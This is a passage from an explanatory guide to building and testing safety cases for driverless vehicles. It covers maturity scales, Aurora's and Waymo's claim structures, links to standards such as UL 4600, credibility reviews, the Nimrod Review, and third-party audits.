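| 2. Defensive driving | The car drives expertly and avoids risky situations | Rates of close passes and hard braking, compared with skilled drivers |
| 3. Systematic hazard analysis | Engineers have analysed driving, malfunctions and forced exits from the ODD | A hazard log that shows the measure for each hazard and who or what carries it out |
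| 4. Functional safety | Backups and a principled method deal with faults | Conformance with ISO 26262 and results of tests with deliberate faults |
| 5. Safety of the intended functionality | Engineers have dealt with unknowns, weather effects, gaps in requirements and machine learning | Conformance with ISO 21448 and a falling rate of new kinds of scenario |
| 6. System-level safety | The analysis covers processes and the whole life cycle, and a safety case shows acceptable safety | A case that follows UL 4600, with records from depots and support staff |
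| 7. Just safety culture | The organization runs and improves all the other levels without relying on blame | Staff reports of their own mistakes, and what managers did about them |

The safety case first appears at level 6, but Koopman says all the levels need to operate at once. Companies tend to work through them in order because of how they raise money, but cybersecurity work should not wait for level 6. The same reasoning applies to culture. A test driver who nodded off at the wheel should be able to say so in the first month of testing, long before the company has a safety case.

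At Level 3, developers that test with people on board can overestimate their maturity. Koopman observes that they may leave a hazard to the driver if it is hard or expensive to fix. The hazard log can then look complete even though the ADS cannot handle many of the entries. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that removing the driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns. A high score achieved with a driver may therefore not last once the driver is removed.

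The scale comes from a blog post that invites comments, and Koopman accepts that its order may vary, since established carmakers usually start functional safety earlier than other developers. It is mainly useful for identifying what a company has not started, and less useful for judging how well the company does what it has started.

### Aviation's four grades

Aviation regulators have a scale for judging the maturity of a safety management system (SMS). The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), whose members include the FAA and its European counterpart, published it in the *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019). An evaluator grades each part of an SMS separately, using one of four grades. The last column of the table applies these grades to the ride-hailing company's rule that somebody reviews every fleet report within 24 hours.

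| Grade | Meaning | Evidence for the 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The SMS documents include it | The written procedure |
| Suitable | It fits the organization's size, nature, complexity and risks | A calculation that six analysts can review 120 reports a day and the fleet produces 110 |
| Operating | Staff use it and it produces an output | Last month's review times, and interviews with the analysts |
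| Effective | It achieves its purpose and improves safety | Dangerous faults that staff found through reports and fixed before anyone got hurt |

When the company adds a second city and the fleet produces 150 reports a day, the rule is no longer suitable, even though its wording has not changed. SM ICG tells evaluators to reconsider suitability whenever the organization or its activities change. Doing so would have caught the backlog before launch.

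An authority should find every process present and suitable before it issues a first approval. It then allows the system time to mature, after which a process that staff do not use leads to a formal finding, and one that they use but that does not have the desired effect leads at most to a suggestion. This sequence is realistic because a company can hardly prove that a process works before using it. But a driverless service can injure someone on its first day, so its developer should have the crucial processes operating before launch, if necessary through drills. For example, the monitoring team could spend a month reviewing reports from cars that still have safety drivers.

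Under this scale, an undocumented process cannot count as operating, however well people carry it out. This rule is reasonable for a safety case because a reviewer cannot check a practice that people share only by word of mouth, though it may annoy a small team whose members all know what to do.

SM ICG advises against turning the grades into a score or using a score as a pass mark. An average would hide the result for the process that matters most, and people would start working to raise the score. The grades also don't directly measure driving performance, so a developer needs separate evidence of how well the car drives. The British defence ministry has another tool, which compares a finished safety case report with an ideal one to find gaps, but a company could do well on it by hiring a good writer.

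### A developer testing with safety drivers

The company whose two analysts counted 12 and 20 likely collisions runs 20 cars in one suburb, each with a safety driver, and plans a driverless service in three years. On Koopman's scale, it has basic driving, much of defensive driving, and a hazard analysis. Its log lists 140 hazards, and for 63 of them (45%) the main safety measure is the safety driver taking over.

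Driver training rates as "operating" on the aviation scale, because the company keeps up-to-date records for every driver and has a procedure that fits its small fleet. The procedure for monitoring a driverless fleet exists only as a draft. The qualification methods are a few months old, and the disagreement between the analysts shows that the data are immature too.

This company can support a formal safety case for testing with drivers in that suburb. The claims would cover how it selects and trains drivers, how it keeps them alert, and whether they can take over in time. The company would have to write these claims itself, as Aurora did, because UL 4600 does not cover such testing. The evidence should include takeover times under realistic conditions, because a training certificate does not show that a tired driver will react within two seconds.

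For the driverless service, the company can support only a working argument. It should write the main claims now, name an owner for each and state what evidence would be enough to support it. The list of 63 hazards is the most useful part of the argument, because each hazard needs a new measure before the driver is removed. Managers can track progress by counting the hazards resolved. If engineers have dealt with only 9 after a year, the company is unlikely to meet its three-year plan.

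The company has formalised the driverless case too early if its evidence links lead mainly to plans, if safety engineers spend more time reformatting claims than analysing hazards, or if a routine sensor change invalidates a branch a fortnight after the team signs it off. It has started the working argument too late if the first draft reveals the uncovered strip after the factory has made the bumper tools. Even the modest case for testing came too late if the cars reached public roads before anyone wrote down why testing was safe.

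### A developer running a driverless fleet

A second company has run 300 driverless cars in two cities for three years. It has an SMS and qualifies every release, but it has no formal safety case. Its cars have a good record. Most of its qualification methods have stayed the same over the last six releases, though two new criteria are still informative.

The company grades its 40 main safety processes on the aviation scale. All 40 are present, but 4 are no longer suitable because the fleet has doubled since they were designed. Staff do not follow 5 of the other 36. The remaining 31 are in operation, and the company can show a safety benefit for 18 of them. An aviation inspector would issue findings on the 5 that staff do not follow and might suggest improvements to the 13 that operate without a demonstrated benefit.

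This is enough for a formal case that covers the present cities and fleet size. The company can use the 31 processes as evidence, but it should state which ones have shown results. It should list the other 9 as open problems, each with an owner, a deadline and, where the risk requires it, a limit on the service. If fleet monitoring is among the 9, the company should cut its mileage to what the team can handle before it signs anything. Waiting until all 40 processes are effective would be a mistake, since some will always be new.

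If the ride-hailing company starts from its existing methods, it could leave out hazards that none of them covers, such as a stranger getting into the car. ASEMS has a procedure for equipment already in service without a safety case. It begins with a top-down review of the likely risks, using accident and defect records and the experience of people who know the equipment. The reviewers then compare the existing safety arrangements with those risks and record what is missing. The company could do the same with three years of fleet reports before it drafts any claims.

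If methods still change with nearly every release, or auditors keep finding that staff don't do what the text describes, the company has formalized too early and should go back to a working argument with tighter limits on the fleet. In a company that started too late, the owner of a method cannot explain why its target is 4 and not 8, because the person who chose it left two years ago. Every claim matches a method the company already had, and six months of writing produce a long document but no new test, target or procedure, even though 9 of the 40 processes needed attention.

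## Writing the case as a map from safety goals to evidence

A ride-hailing company with 31 of its 40 safety processes working already has much of the evidence for a formal safety case. But different departments keep that evidence in files for different standards, and the files often duplicate one another. The solution is to write a single argument and link each claim to the record that supports it, wherever it is kept. Aurora and Waymo both do this, although Aurora starts from its goals and Waymo from its methods.

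### One test result in four files

Cieslik and colleagues list nine standards or families of standards that bear on the safety argument for an ADS, not counting those for cybersecurity. Some define terms, some set out processes, and UL 4600 works as a checklist. A developer who treats each standard as a separate project ends up with one file on faults, another on functional shortcomings, a third on cybersecurity and a manual for operations. Because few hazards fall under only one standard, the same test result appears in several of these files.

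Suppose the test team stages 59 trials in March of the short-range sensor that covers the strip beside the car. The sensor detects the dummy every time, which supports a miss rate below one in twenty. The team copies this figure from its report into the file on shortcomings. The fault analysts copy it into their file, and the depot manager puts it in the operations manual to explain why washing once a night is enough. In June the team repeats the trials with new software, and the sensor misses the dummy once. That supports only a miss rate below about one in thirteen, which does not meet the company's limit of one in twenty. The team corrects its report and the file on shortcomings, but nobody tells the fault analysts or the depot. An auditor who opens the fault file will find the March figure and conclude that the sensor is good enough.

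A single argument has one claim about the miss rate and one test report, and everyone who needs the figure follows the link. Waymo's template has a column for links to internal evidence. Torc, another developer of driverless trucks, wants the ordinary work of designing, building and testing software to produce the evidence as well. Its chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, thinks a company should improve its development process if generating evidence "feels like extra work".

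If a link from a claim to a test report always opens the newest version, the June result replaces the March result without notice, even though somebody signed the claim in April. If the link stays fixed on the March version, the claim rests on an old result. A sensible compromise is to fix the link to one version and alert the claim's owner when a newer one appears. The link should also specify which figure the claim relies on, because a long report may contain one result that supports the claim and another that undermines it.

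### Building downward from the goals

Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) describes how the company breaks down its top-level claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe. Five principles together cover the whole claim, and Aurora divides each principle into several layers of claims, until evidence directly supports the lowest ones. Aurora has published the top four levels.

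Slides from Aurora list 239 of the 460 claims under normal driving, 45 under faults and failures, 57 under continuous improvement, 79 under misuse and unavoidable events, and 40 under the trustworthiness of the company. Each claim's number gives its place in the structure. For example, G1.4.1.4.2, which restricts vehicle keys to qualified operators, is five levels down in the branch on normal driving.

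The number of claims that apply depends on the kind of operation. According to *The Lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora*, the case for trucks with an operator on board had about 200 claims in 2022, and the driverless case had almost 500. A third case, for driverless trucks that customers own and run, had about 550. Removing the operator more than doubled the number of claims, even though the claims about hiring and training operators no longer applied. By 2025, Aurora had a safety objective to complete and maintain a case for each product release on public roads, including the ODD where that release will operate.

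Aurora expects two kinds of evidence. Product evidence includes specifications, test plans and test results. Process evidence shows that people produced the product evidence with enough rigour, review and independence. For the sensor, the results of the 59 trials would be product evidence, and an audit confirming that the team followed its trial procedure would be process evidence.

The main advantage of working downward from safety goals is that a gap shows up as a claim without evidence. If the case claims that the ADS detects anyone beside the car before it pulls away, somebody has to look for the evidence, and may find that no department is responsible for the area beside the car. Beuse and Lieu add that the claims state what the company must achieve but leave engineering teams free to decide how.

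That freedom has a drawback, because a broad claim is easy to satisfy. Aurora gives the example of a claim that the company measures and analyses safety performance indicators and uses them to monitor safety. A team that tracked the wrong indicators would still satisfy this claim as worded.

Working downward from the safety goals can also miss useful work that staff already do. Suppose the brushes in the depot's automatic wash don't reach the side lenses, so a cleaner wipes them by hand, but the case includes only the claim that the depot washes every car each night. A manager who wants to save ten minutes per car can then end the hand-wiping without contradicting any claim.

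### Building upward from the methods

Waymo starts from the methods its staff already use and writes claims about each one. If the company in the example did the same, the people who run the depot would describe how they clean the cars, and the safety case would probably include the hand-wiping.

The weakness is that the safety case may never include a claim about a hazard that no method covers. Waymo uses its five dimensions to look for such gaps. Favarò and colleagues say the approach extends to other hazards, but they set out dimensions only for driving behaviour, with no equivalent check for hazards like a stranger getting into the car.

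In practice the two approaches overlap. Waymo also argues from the top down, since it justifies each criterion by society's expectations and best practice, and Aurora's evidence comes from its teams' normal work. A developer can work in both directions and look for gaps. Suppose the ride-hailing company writes 300 claims from the top down, matches them to its 40 safety processes, and finds 22 claims with no record and 3 processes with no claim. The 22 claims need new evidence or a change to the service. The 3 processes may be a waste of time, or they may be safeguards, like the hand-wiping, that nobody had written down.

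### Waymo's claim pattern

Waymo writes one claim for each acceptance criterion, always in the same form. The claim is that the criterion provides an explicit way to evaluate how the driverless service will perform, for a stated context and a stated part of the five dimensions. Two subclaims support it:

- The criterion is reasonable.
- The method provides credible evidence that the release meets the criterion.

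Keeping these apart is useful because either can fail without the other. The test company whose two analysts counted 12 and 20 likely collisions may have had a reasonable limit of 4 per 100,000 miles, but its evidence was not credible. Another company could have excellent data showing that it meets a limit that is far too lax.

Each subclaim then breaks down into rows of a table. Favarò and colleagues give only an overview of how Waymo fills in the table for collision avoidance testing, which compares the ADS with NIEON, a simulated attentive driver. The entry below is therefore an illustration that uses facts from Kusano and colleagues and invented record numbers. It supports the second subclaim for the San Francisco and Phoenix release. The column headings from Waymo's table are listed down the left side.

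| Column | What it holds | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The use the claim applies to, such as the planned scale | Driverless ride-hailing in San Francisco and central Phoenix, with the ADS working normally and another road user starting the conflict |
| Number | The argument's place in the case | A.2.1 |
| Argument | The reasoning in support of the claim | In each of 35 scenario groups, the release does at least as well as NIEON on collisions and on serious injury events |
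| Evidence | Links to internal records | Results for this release (CAT-31), scenario library (LIB-12), comparison of simulator and test track (TRK-09) |
| Limitations and scope | Known weaknesses, and what the argument leaves out | Excludes conflicts the car starts, degraded sensors and follow-on collisions. Track tests do not check the simulator on conflicts between vehicles. A rerun can shift a group's score by up to 1.5% of its scenarios |
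| Counter-argument | Alternatives, and why the company rejected them | A single score for all scenarios would be simpler, but good results with cars could hide bad results with pedestrians |

In a row for the first subclaim, the company would instead defend the choice of NIEON. The counter-argument might be that the ADS should avoid every collision. The company would reject this because no driver could avoid every emergency that someone else causes.

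Waymo added the last two columns in response to Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, who argues that tree-shaped arguments encourage confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support and overlooking contrary evidence. Favarò and colleagues accept that their own structure may have the same problem. The limitations column is meant to keep the neat, consistent format from making the results look stronger than they are. In the counter-argument column, authors must explain why they rejected the alternatives.

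Both columns are worth copying, but people can fill them in without much thought. An author can pick weak alternatives to reject, and a limitation does little good if nobody acts on it. The company could require each entry in the limitations column to name the claim elsewhere in the case that addresses it. For example, the entry on degraded sensors would point to the claim about the self-check. If nobody can find a claim that addresses follow-on collisions, the case has a gap.

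### A table or a diagram

When Favarò and colleagues wrote, Waymo kept its case in ordinary language without diagrams, mainly so that staff would find the documents usable and keep them up to date. The usual alternative is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which a goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals together support a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Other symbols hold context, assumptions and justifications. One type of arrow connects a goal to its support and another connects it to its context, while a diamond marks a goal not yet developed. The arrows must not form a loop, so a goal cannot appear in its own chain of support.

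Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, give a worked example about pedestrians:

- Goal 1: the ADS is safe with respect to pedestrians.
- Goal 2: the average time between collisions with pedestrians is long enough.
- Strategy: set a separate limit for each range of impact speeds.
- Goal 3: collisions at less than 10 km/h happen no more than once in 100,000 hours.
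- Goal 4: on a given kind of road, no more than a stated share of encounters with pedestrians end in such a collision.

The share in goal 4 is the allowed collision rate divided by the encounter rate. Krook and colleagues assume that on urban roads at 50 km/h, the car encounters a pedestrian on the road once in 1,000 hours. If it may have one slow collision in 100,000 hours, then at most 1,000/100,000, or 1%, of the encounters may end in one. For impacts above 40 km/h, the limit is one collision in a billion hours, or one encounter in a million.

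The diagram makes it easy to see how the numbers follow from the general goal. But five ranges of impact speed and seven combinations of road type and driving speed give 35 versions of goal 4. Krook and colleagues draw one, and still direct readers to a larger copy of the diagram elsewhere. A table could show all 35 limits on half a page, but it would be harder to see that they all depend on the same strategy.

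Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, note that safety cases often exceed 500 pages and that ordinary prose can leave the argument unclear. They use structured prose, which labels every claim, assumption and piece of evidence and which a company can convert into a GSN diagram. Their short example argues that a map system is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard they identified, and it includes the assumption that they identified all the hazards. That assumption is probably the hardest part of the argument to defend, but the diagram gives it no special emphasis.

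How a company stores the links between claims and evidence matters more for traceability than whether it uses a table or a diagram. Links from a diagram in a slide deck or a table in a text document break when someone moves a file. Tables are easier to keep up to date because the owner of a row can edit it without redrawing anything. However, the edit can undermine another row without the owner noticing, because a table does not show the dependency as an arrow would.

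A company with hundreds of claims would do best to store each claim and its links once, then generate both diagrams and tables from them. Managers and assessors could use a diagram of the upper levels, and the people who maintain the evidence could use tables for the rest. Aurora's clickable public version similarly shows only the top four levels.

### One record for several standards

The same store can hold cross-references to standards and regulations. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, argue that the claim-based case of UL 4600 fits with the design principles, risk criteria and validation measures of ISO/TS 5083. The UN's global rules also require manufacturers to submit a case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on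 automated driving systems*.

The table below shows how three of the ride-hailing company's records could serve all of these. The matching is illustrative. The UL 4600 clause numbers are from the 2022 edition, and the ISO/TS 5083 headings from the 2025 edition.

| Record | UL 4600 | ISO/TS 5083 | UN global rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged trials of the short-range sensor | Verification and validation | Clause 8, validation | Credible test methods |
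| Depot's washing log | Clause 15, which includes maintenance | Clause 9.2.5, inspection, maintenance and repair | Audited safety management system |
| Monthly count of dirty lenses | Clause 16, metrics and safety performance indicators | Clause 9.2.2, field monitoring | In-service monitoring |

Each record stays in one place, so when the trials produce a new result, the company updates one report instead of three submissions. But readers need different things from that report. UL explains that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, so a company cannot use it to justify a miss rate of one in twenty. ISO/TS 5083 is a better starting point because it has a clause on defining risk acceptance criteria. For the UN rules, UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. An authority may therefore care less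 about the 59 successes than about whether a dummy on a dry track resembles a rider on a wet street. Sidley adds that authorities may require further tests. The cross-reference should record both the clause number and what each reader wants to know.

Someone who knows the standards well has to do the matching, because the terminology conflicts. Hazards from refuelling, towing and maintenance come under "non-operational safety" in UL 4600, but Waymo calls them "in-service operational", so a keyword search for "operational" would turn up the wrong records.

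Outsiders also can't open internal links. Beuse and Lieu suggest a report that explains the claims and puts the evidence in context, so that readers don't have to read thousands of items. Such a report is a copy and will go out of date, so the company should generate it from the store, date it and note which version of the case it describes.

In 2026 the assessment company Edge Case spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case against UL 4600, ISO 26262, an AVSC best practice and US federal safety elements. It examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of the claims, and reached a favourable verdict. Aurora paid for the review, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says the director does not choose projects or influence reports. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that Aurora's trucks are safe, but the review suggests that a company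 doesn't need a separate case for each standard.

### Replacing a sensor

Suppose the supplier stops making the short-range sensor and the ride-hailing company chooses a replacement. According to Torc's account of its safety case, engineers need to find out after any change which parts of the case it affects, what evidence they must update and whether their assumptions still hold. The ride-hailing company searches its store for records that name the old sensor and finds six, which support six of the 300 claims.

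| Claim | Linked record | What the engineers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors cover the whole strip | Coverage survey of production cars | Reopen, because the new sensor has a narrower view |
| The sensor misses a person at most one time in twenty | 59 staged trials | Reopen, because every trial used the old sensor |
| The self-check holds any car with a dirty or dead sensor | Tests with mud and with the power cut | Reopen, because the new sensor signals dirt differently |
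| Outsiders cannot alter the sensor's software | Analysis of known weaknesses | Reopen, because the software is new |
| The depot cleans every lens each night | Washing log | Keep, because the same wash suits the new lens |
| The ADS avoids collisions at least as well as NIEON | Simulation results | Keep, because the ADS does not use this sensor in those scenarios |

Adding the new sensor reopens four claims at the bottom of the map and every claim above them, including the top-level claim that the service is safe. The bottom four are the useful result, because almost any change would reopen the top-level claim. Without the map, the test team would probably have remembered its own trials, but the cybersecurity team might not have heard about the sensor.

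The new coverage survey shows that the replacement sensor leaves 3% of the strip uncovered, near the front wheel. If it misses one person in fifty elsewhere, as the old sensor did, and people are equally likely to be anywhere in the strip, the overall miss rate is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02, or 4.9%, just inside the limit of one in twenty. But the claim that sensors cover the whole strip is now false, and this sensor would not detect someone crouching by the front wheel. The company would also struggle to prove that the rate is within the limit, because 59 new trials spread evenly over the strip would have only a 5% chance of producing no misses. Changing the mount to close the gap is easier than justifying the gap, and the engineers then repeat the survey and the trials.

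The search misses the new sensor's effect on the monitoring team. The sensor is quicker to report dirt, so the fleet now sends 25 more reports a day. The team can review 120 a day and was already receiving 110, so a backlog grows by 15 a day. The search did not reopen the claim that staff review every report within 24 hours, because the evidence for it is a list of review times that contains no reference to a sensor. Following links finds only the dependencies that somebody recorded, so the engineers should also ask the people who run the depot, the support desk and the monitoring team how a change will affect their work.

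A link can also be correct and up to date while the evidence behind it is poor. An auditor could follow the link from the claim to the washing log and find an entry for every car. But the log only shows which cars went through the wash, so it would look the same if the manager had ended the hand-wiping and the side lenses were coming out muddy. The share of claims with linked evidence is also a bad measure of progress, because a company could reach 100% by attaching training manuals. After evidence is linked to a claim, Aurora separately assesses whether the evidence is sufficient. For the washing claim, that would mean sending someone to the depot at night to look at the lenses as the cars leave the wash.

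## Testing whether the case is credible

Sending someone to the depot at night tests one piece of evidence. A developer also has to test the limits the case sets and the reasoning that connects its claims. Favarò and colleagues found no agreed way to do this, so Waymo devised its own, the Case Credibility Assessment (CCA), before writing its formal case. A harder problem is that the people who run such a test usually want the case to pass.

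### Five questions about one claim

The CCA works down from the top-level goal to check whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together make a sound argument. It also works up from the evidence to check whether the evidence is rigorous and covers enough. Finally, it checks whether staff follow the processes in practice.

The example here is the claim that the short-range sensor misses a person beside the car at most one time in twenty. That limit comes from a criterion of at most one injury per 20 million departures. The answers below are invented, and all of them fail.

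With 50,000 departures a day, the criterion allows about one injury every 400 days. The engineer who set it explains that the company derived it from the supplier's promised miss rate of one in twenty. That shows only that the sensor can meet the limit, not that the limit is reasonable. A better justification would start with evidence from outside the company, such as how often human taxi drivers injure people while pulling away from a kerb.

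Assessing suitability, the CCA's term for whether the whole argument holds, includes checking for fallacies. Here the sensor team accepts a self-check that misses thin films of mud because the depot washes every car at night. The depot manager accepts one wash a night because the self-check will stop any car that gets dirty during the day. Each claim looks well supported when read alone, but each relies on the other to cover its weakness. A car can therefore drive in the afternoon with a thin film of mud that the self-check misses and the depot has not yet washed off.

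To judge how far they can trust the evidence, reviewers look at the engineering behind it and at how consistently staff followed the process. The test report shows 59 trials without a miss, but the team ran 61 and dropped two misses as set-up errors after seeing the results. With two misses in 61 trials, the team can claim only that the miss rate is below about one in ten, twice the limit.

Tests have good coverage if they represent the conditions that matter. Suppose every trial took place on a dry track, where the sensor misses 1% of people, but a fifth of real departures are in the wet, where it misses 30%. The overall miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%, so the sensor fails even if the team reported every trial honestly. More dry trials would not reveal the higher miss rate in the wet.

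To check implementation, an auditor compares the written procedure with the fleet's records. The procedure requires staff to clean the lens whenever the self-check holds a car. In one wet month the self-check held 300 cars, and remote staff released 240 of them without sending anyone to clean the lens.

Waymo's staff later turned part of this into a scoring system. *Assessing a Safety Case* gives each claim two scores, one for procedural support (whether the company has specified the process) and one for implementation support (whether it can show that staff apply it). The self-check would score well on the first and badly on the second, a difference that a single score could hide. The system also gives each piece of evidence its own status. It is mainly for deciding internally what to improve, and its developers call it a starting point for a full CCA. Favarò and colleagues concede that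 deciding whether a criterion is met can still depend on expert opinion.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, whose criticism led Waymo to add limitations and counter-arguments to its claim table, advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In a 2014 post to a system-safety mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she recalls that many people at the time of the commission thought safety cases would solve the industry's troubles. She read everything available on the subject and wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), which opposes using safety cases as a basis for US regulation.

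Leveson's main argument is that confirmation bias affects the people who review a safety case as well as those who write it, so adding another reviewer does not remove it. A reviewer who sees "59 trials, no misses" may check the statistics carefully and never ask how many trials the team ran in total.

Leveson would rather have regulators use past experience to prescribe what companies must do, and reasons that a company required to follow a specific process cannot choose which information the regulator sees. This is partly convincing. A rule that required 61 trials on a wet road, with every result reported, would leave the test team little to select. But a rule that requires a hazard analysis still lets engineers decide which hazards to list, and driverless services have a short history on which to base detailed rules. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes a regulation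 that seemed sensible but proved counter-productive, because concentrating the available water where it mattered would have worked much better.

In *Nancy's White Papers*, Leveson objects to how much effort goes into assuring a system after its design is complete. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at the University of York, reject the idea that developers always leave safety cases until the end, although Waymo did begin its formal case late.

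Habli and colleagues accept confirmation bias as a credible concern. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of it. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, however, a contributor to the mailing list praises the assessors they know in safety-case industries and sees no systematic bias in their work. This is one person's impression, and people are bad at noticing a bias they share.

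### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe because of design flaws that were 30 years old.

Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the Nimrod inquiry, recalls in his speech *Zen and Safety Cases* that the military outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004–05 and received a large amount of paper concluding that the aircraft was safe. The case missed obvious risks. In the inquiry's report, the Nimrod Review, he blamed a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

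Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes the review's explanation that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case became a box-ticking exercise. A long record can be misleading when the accident is rare. If a fault had a 2% chance each year of destroying an aircraft, the chance of 30 years without a loss would be 55%. A company with three good years of driverless operation could easily make the same mistake.

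Critics use Nimrod as evidence against safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* gives it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to improve it. But the Nimrod review also described the safety case as the best opportunity to prevent the accident, which makes sense only if a competent one could have identified the pipe as a hazard. Nimrod is good evidence that a safety case can be worthless and that a bad one may reassure people who ought to be worried, but it is weaker evidence that the military would have done better without one.

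### Searching for reasons a claim could be false

The limitations and counter-arguments in Waymo's claim table help against this sort of complacency only if the author thinks of the important ones. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method gives the search for objections a larger role. Developers look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim or a step in the reasoning could be wrong. They must answer each one or openly accept it as a residual risk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes the aim as a state in which no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe.

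For the sensor, the list might include these:

- Mud can blind the sensor. The team confirms this on a wet track, changes the self-check and repeats the trials.
- The dummy may be easier to detect than a person in a wet coat. The team measures both and finds no difference. This supports what Assurance 2.0 calls a side claim, here that results with dummies apply to people.
- Someone could step into the strip between the sensor's last reading and the first turn of the wheels. The gap is a tenth of a second, and the company accepts the remaining risk and records why.

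People still have to think of the defeaters, but the 2025 framework from researchers at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve gives them a more systematic way to do so. It divides development into three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and post-deployment) and breaks each phase into steps. At every step, developers consider six factors taken from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment.

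Applied to the depot, those headings would prompt useful questions. Does a tired cleaner skip the side lenses? Can the brushes reach them? Is one wash a night enough? Does the detergent leave a film? Does the log record clean lenses or only washed cars? What happens when it rains on the way out? The headings would be less likely to reveal that the depot and the sensor team are relying on each other, because that problem arises between two steps.

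The framework comes with spreadsheet templates and a case study of driving software that uses AI from end to end. Its developers list the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among the remaining limitations of Assurance 2.0. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) adds that researchers use terms such as "doubt", "defeater" and "uncertainty" without an agreed classification, so their methods may overlook whole categories of weakness.

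A team can also fill its list with defeaters it already knows how to answer. A simple check is to count how many defeaters led to a change in the car, the service or the claim. If a company lists 200 and answers them all without changing anything, either the car is very good or the team chose easy defeaters.

### Three layers of independence

Waymo also guards against bias by dividing the work. Certified safety experts who neither developed nor practised the qualification methods write the case. Subject experts inside the company, including the owner of each method, then check that the case describes the methods correctly. Finally, another internal reviewer, independent of both groups, looks for bias.

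Each layer of review catches different mistakes. Someone outside the sensor team is more likely to ask why the trial numbers run to 61 when the report has 59 results. The owner of the trials would notice if the author had written "production cars" when the team used a prototype. The last reviewer is useful because authors and owners who have worked together for months may have convinced each other of something that is wrong.

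But the people in all three layers work for the same company. They may share training, data and an interest in launching on time, and it is hard to tell from their results how much they all overlook. Suppose two reviewers read the same branch separately. One finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The first reviewer therefore caught 60% of the faults the second found. If they work independently, the first reviewer's 12 faults are probably about 60% of the total, which would be about 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 would be left. But if both learned the job from the same colleagues and have the same blind spots, there could be many more.

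Internal review also cannot give the public a reason to trust the result, because outsiders cannot see how hard the reviewers looked or what management did with their findings. Hiring another organization helps only if it does the job well. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the inquiry found significant failures by QinetiQ, by BAE Systems, which produced the case, and by the Ministry of Defence.

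The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* gives some protection against a superficial review. It has assessors first understand the system and its importance for safety, then decide how rigorous to be. They must also provide evidence and argument for their own judgements. The guidance recommends involving them during design, when they can learn things that support or refute later claims in the safety case.

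### Third-party audits, 2024 to 2026

Several developers have paid for outside reviews. Aurora, Waymo (2025) and the automated delivery truck operator Gatik (2025) announced favourable results from the certification body TÜV SÜD. Edge Case later reviewed Aurora's safety case.

| Review | What the reviewers examined | Standard | Announced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, by TÜV SÜD, 2024 | SMS | AVSC's guidance on SMSs | Aurora implements the guidance consistently |
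| Gatik, by TÜV SÜD, April 2025 | Approach to the safety case and to functional safety | TÜV SÜD's own framework for automated vehicles | The approach meets the framework's requirements |
| Waymo, by TÜV SÜD, November 2025 | Policies for creating claims, choosing evidence and managing the case, with staff interviews | AVSC's best practice on assessing claims, and ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases | The programme satisfies both |
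| Aurora, by Edge Case, 2026 | Structure of the whole case and a sample of claims | UL 4600, ISO 26262, AVSC's best practice, US federal safety elements and others | The case is well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained |

Such announcements need careful reading. In October 2024, Gatik committed to launching driverless deliveries at scale once it satisfied an outside assessment. In April 2025, it announced in a press release that TÜV SÜD had "independently validated" the safety case evaluation. Gatik then replaced that release with a corrected one describing the review as a "preliminary assessment" and a "progress checkpoint".

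Waymo's audit went further because it included interviews, which can reveal whether staff know and follow a policy. In the CCA's terms, the audit mainly tested implementation and the rigour of processes, so a company could pass it with a criterion that is far too lax. For Waymo's remote assistance programme, TÜV SÜD also spent several days on site watching the work. A similar visit to the people who produce the evidence would strengthen an audit of the safety case.

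Edge Case examined the claims themselves and chose which ones to review, which prevents a company from steering reviewers to its best work. It did not say how many it chose. If 25 of a case's 500 claims rest on bad evidence, a random sample of 30 has about a 20% chance of missing all 25.

Another weakness is that the companies under audit can help write the standard and block a version they dislike. AutoVision News (2023) lists Aurora, Torc and Waymo among AVSC's core members, and SAE Update (2024) reports that members must agree unanimously before AVSC publishes a best practice. The members' experience probably makes the standard more practical, but the unanimity rule gives AVSC little scope to require something that one member cannot do. AVSC issued its best practice on assessing claims on 14 October 2025, only a few weeks before Waymo announced that it had passed.

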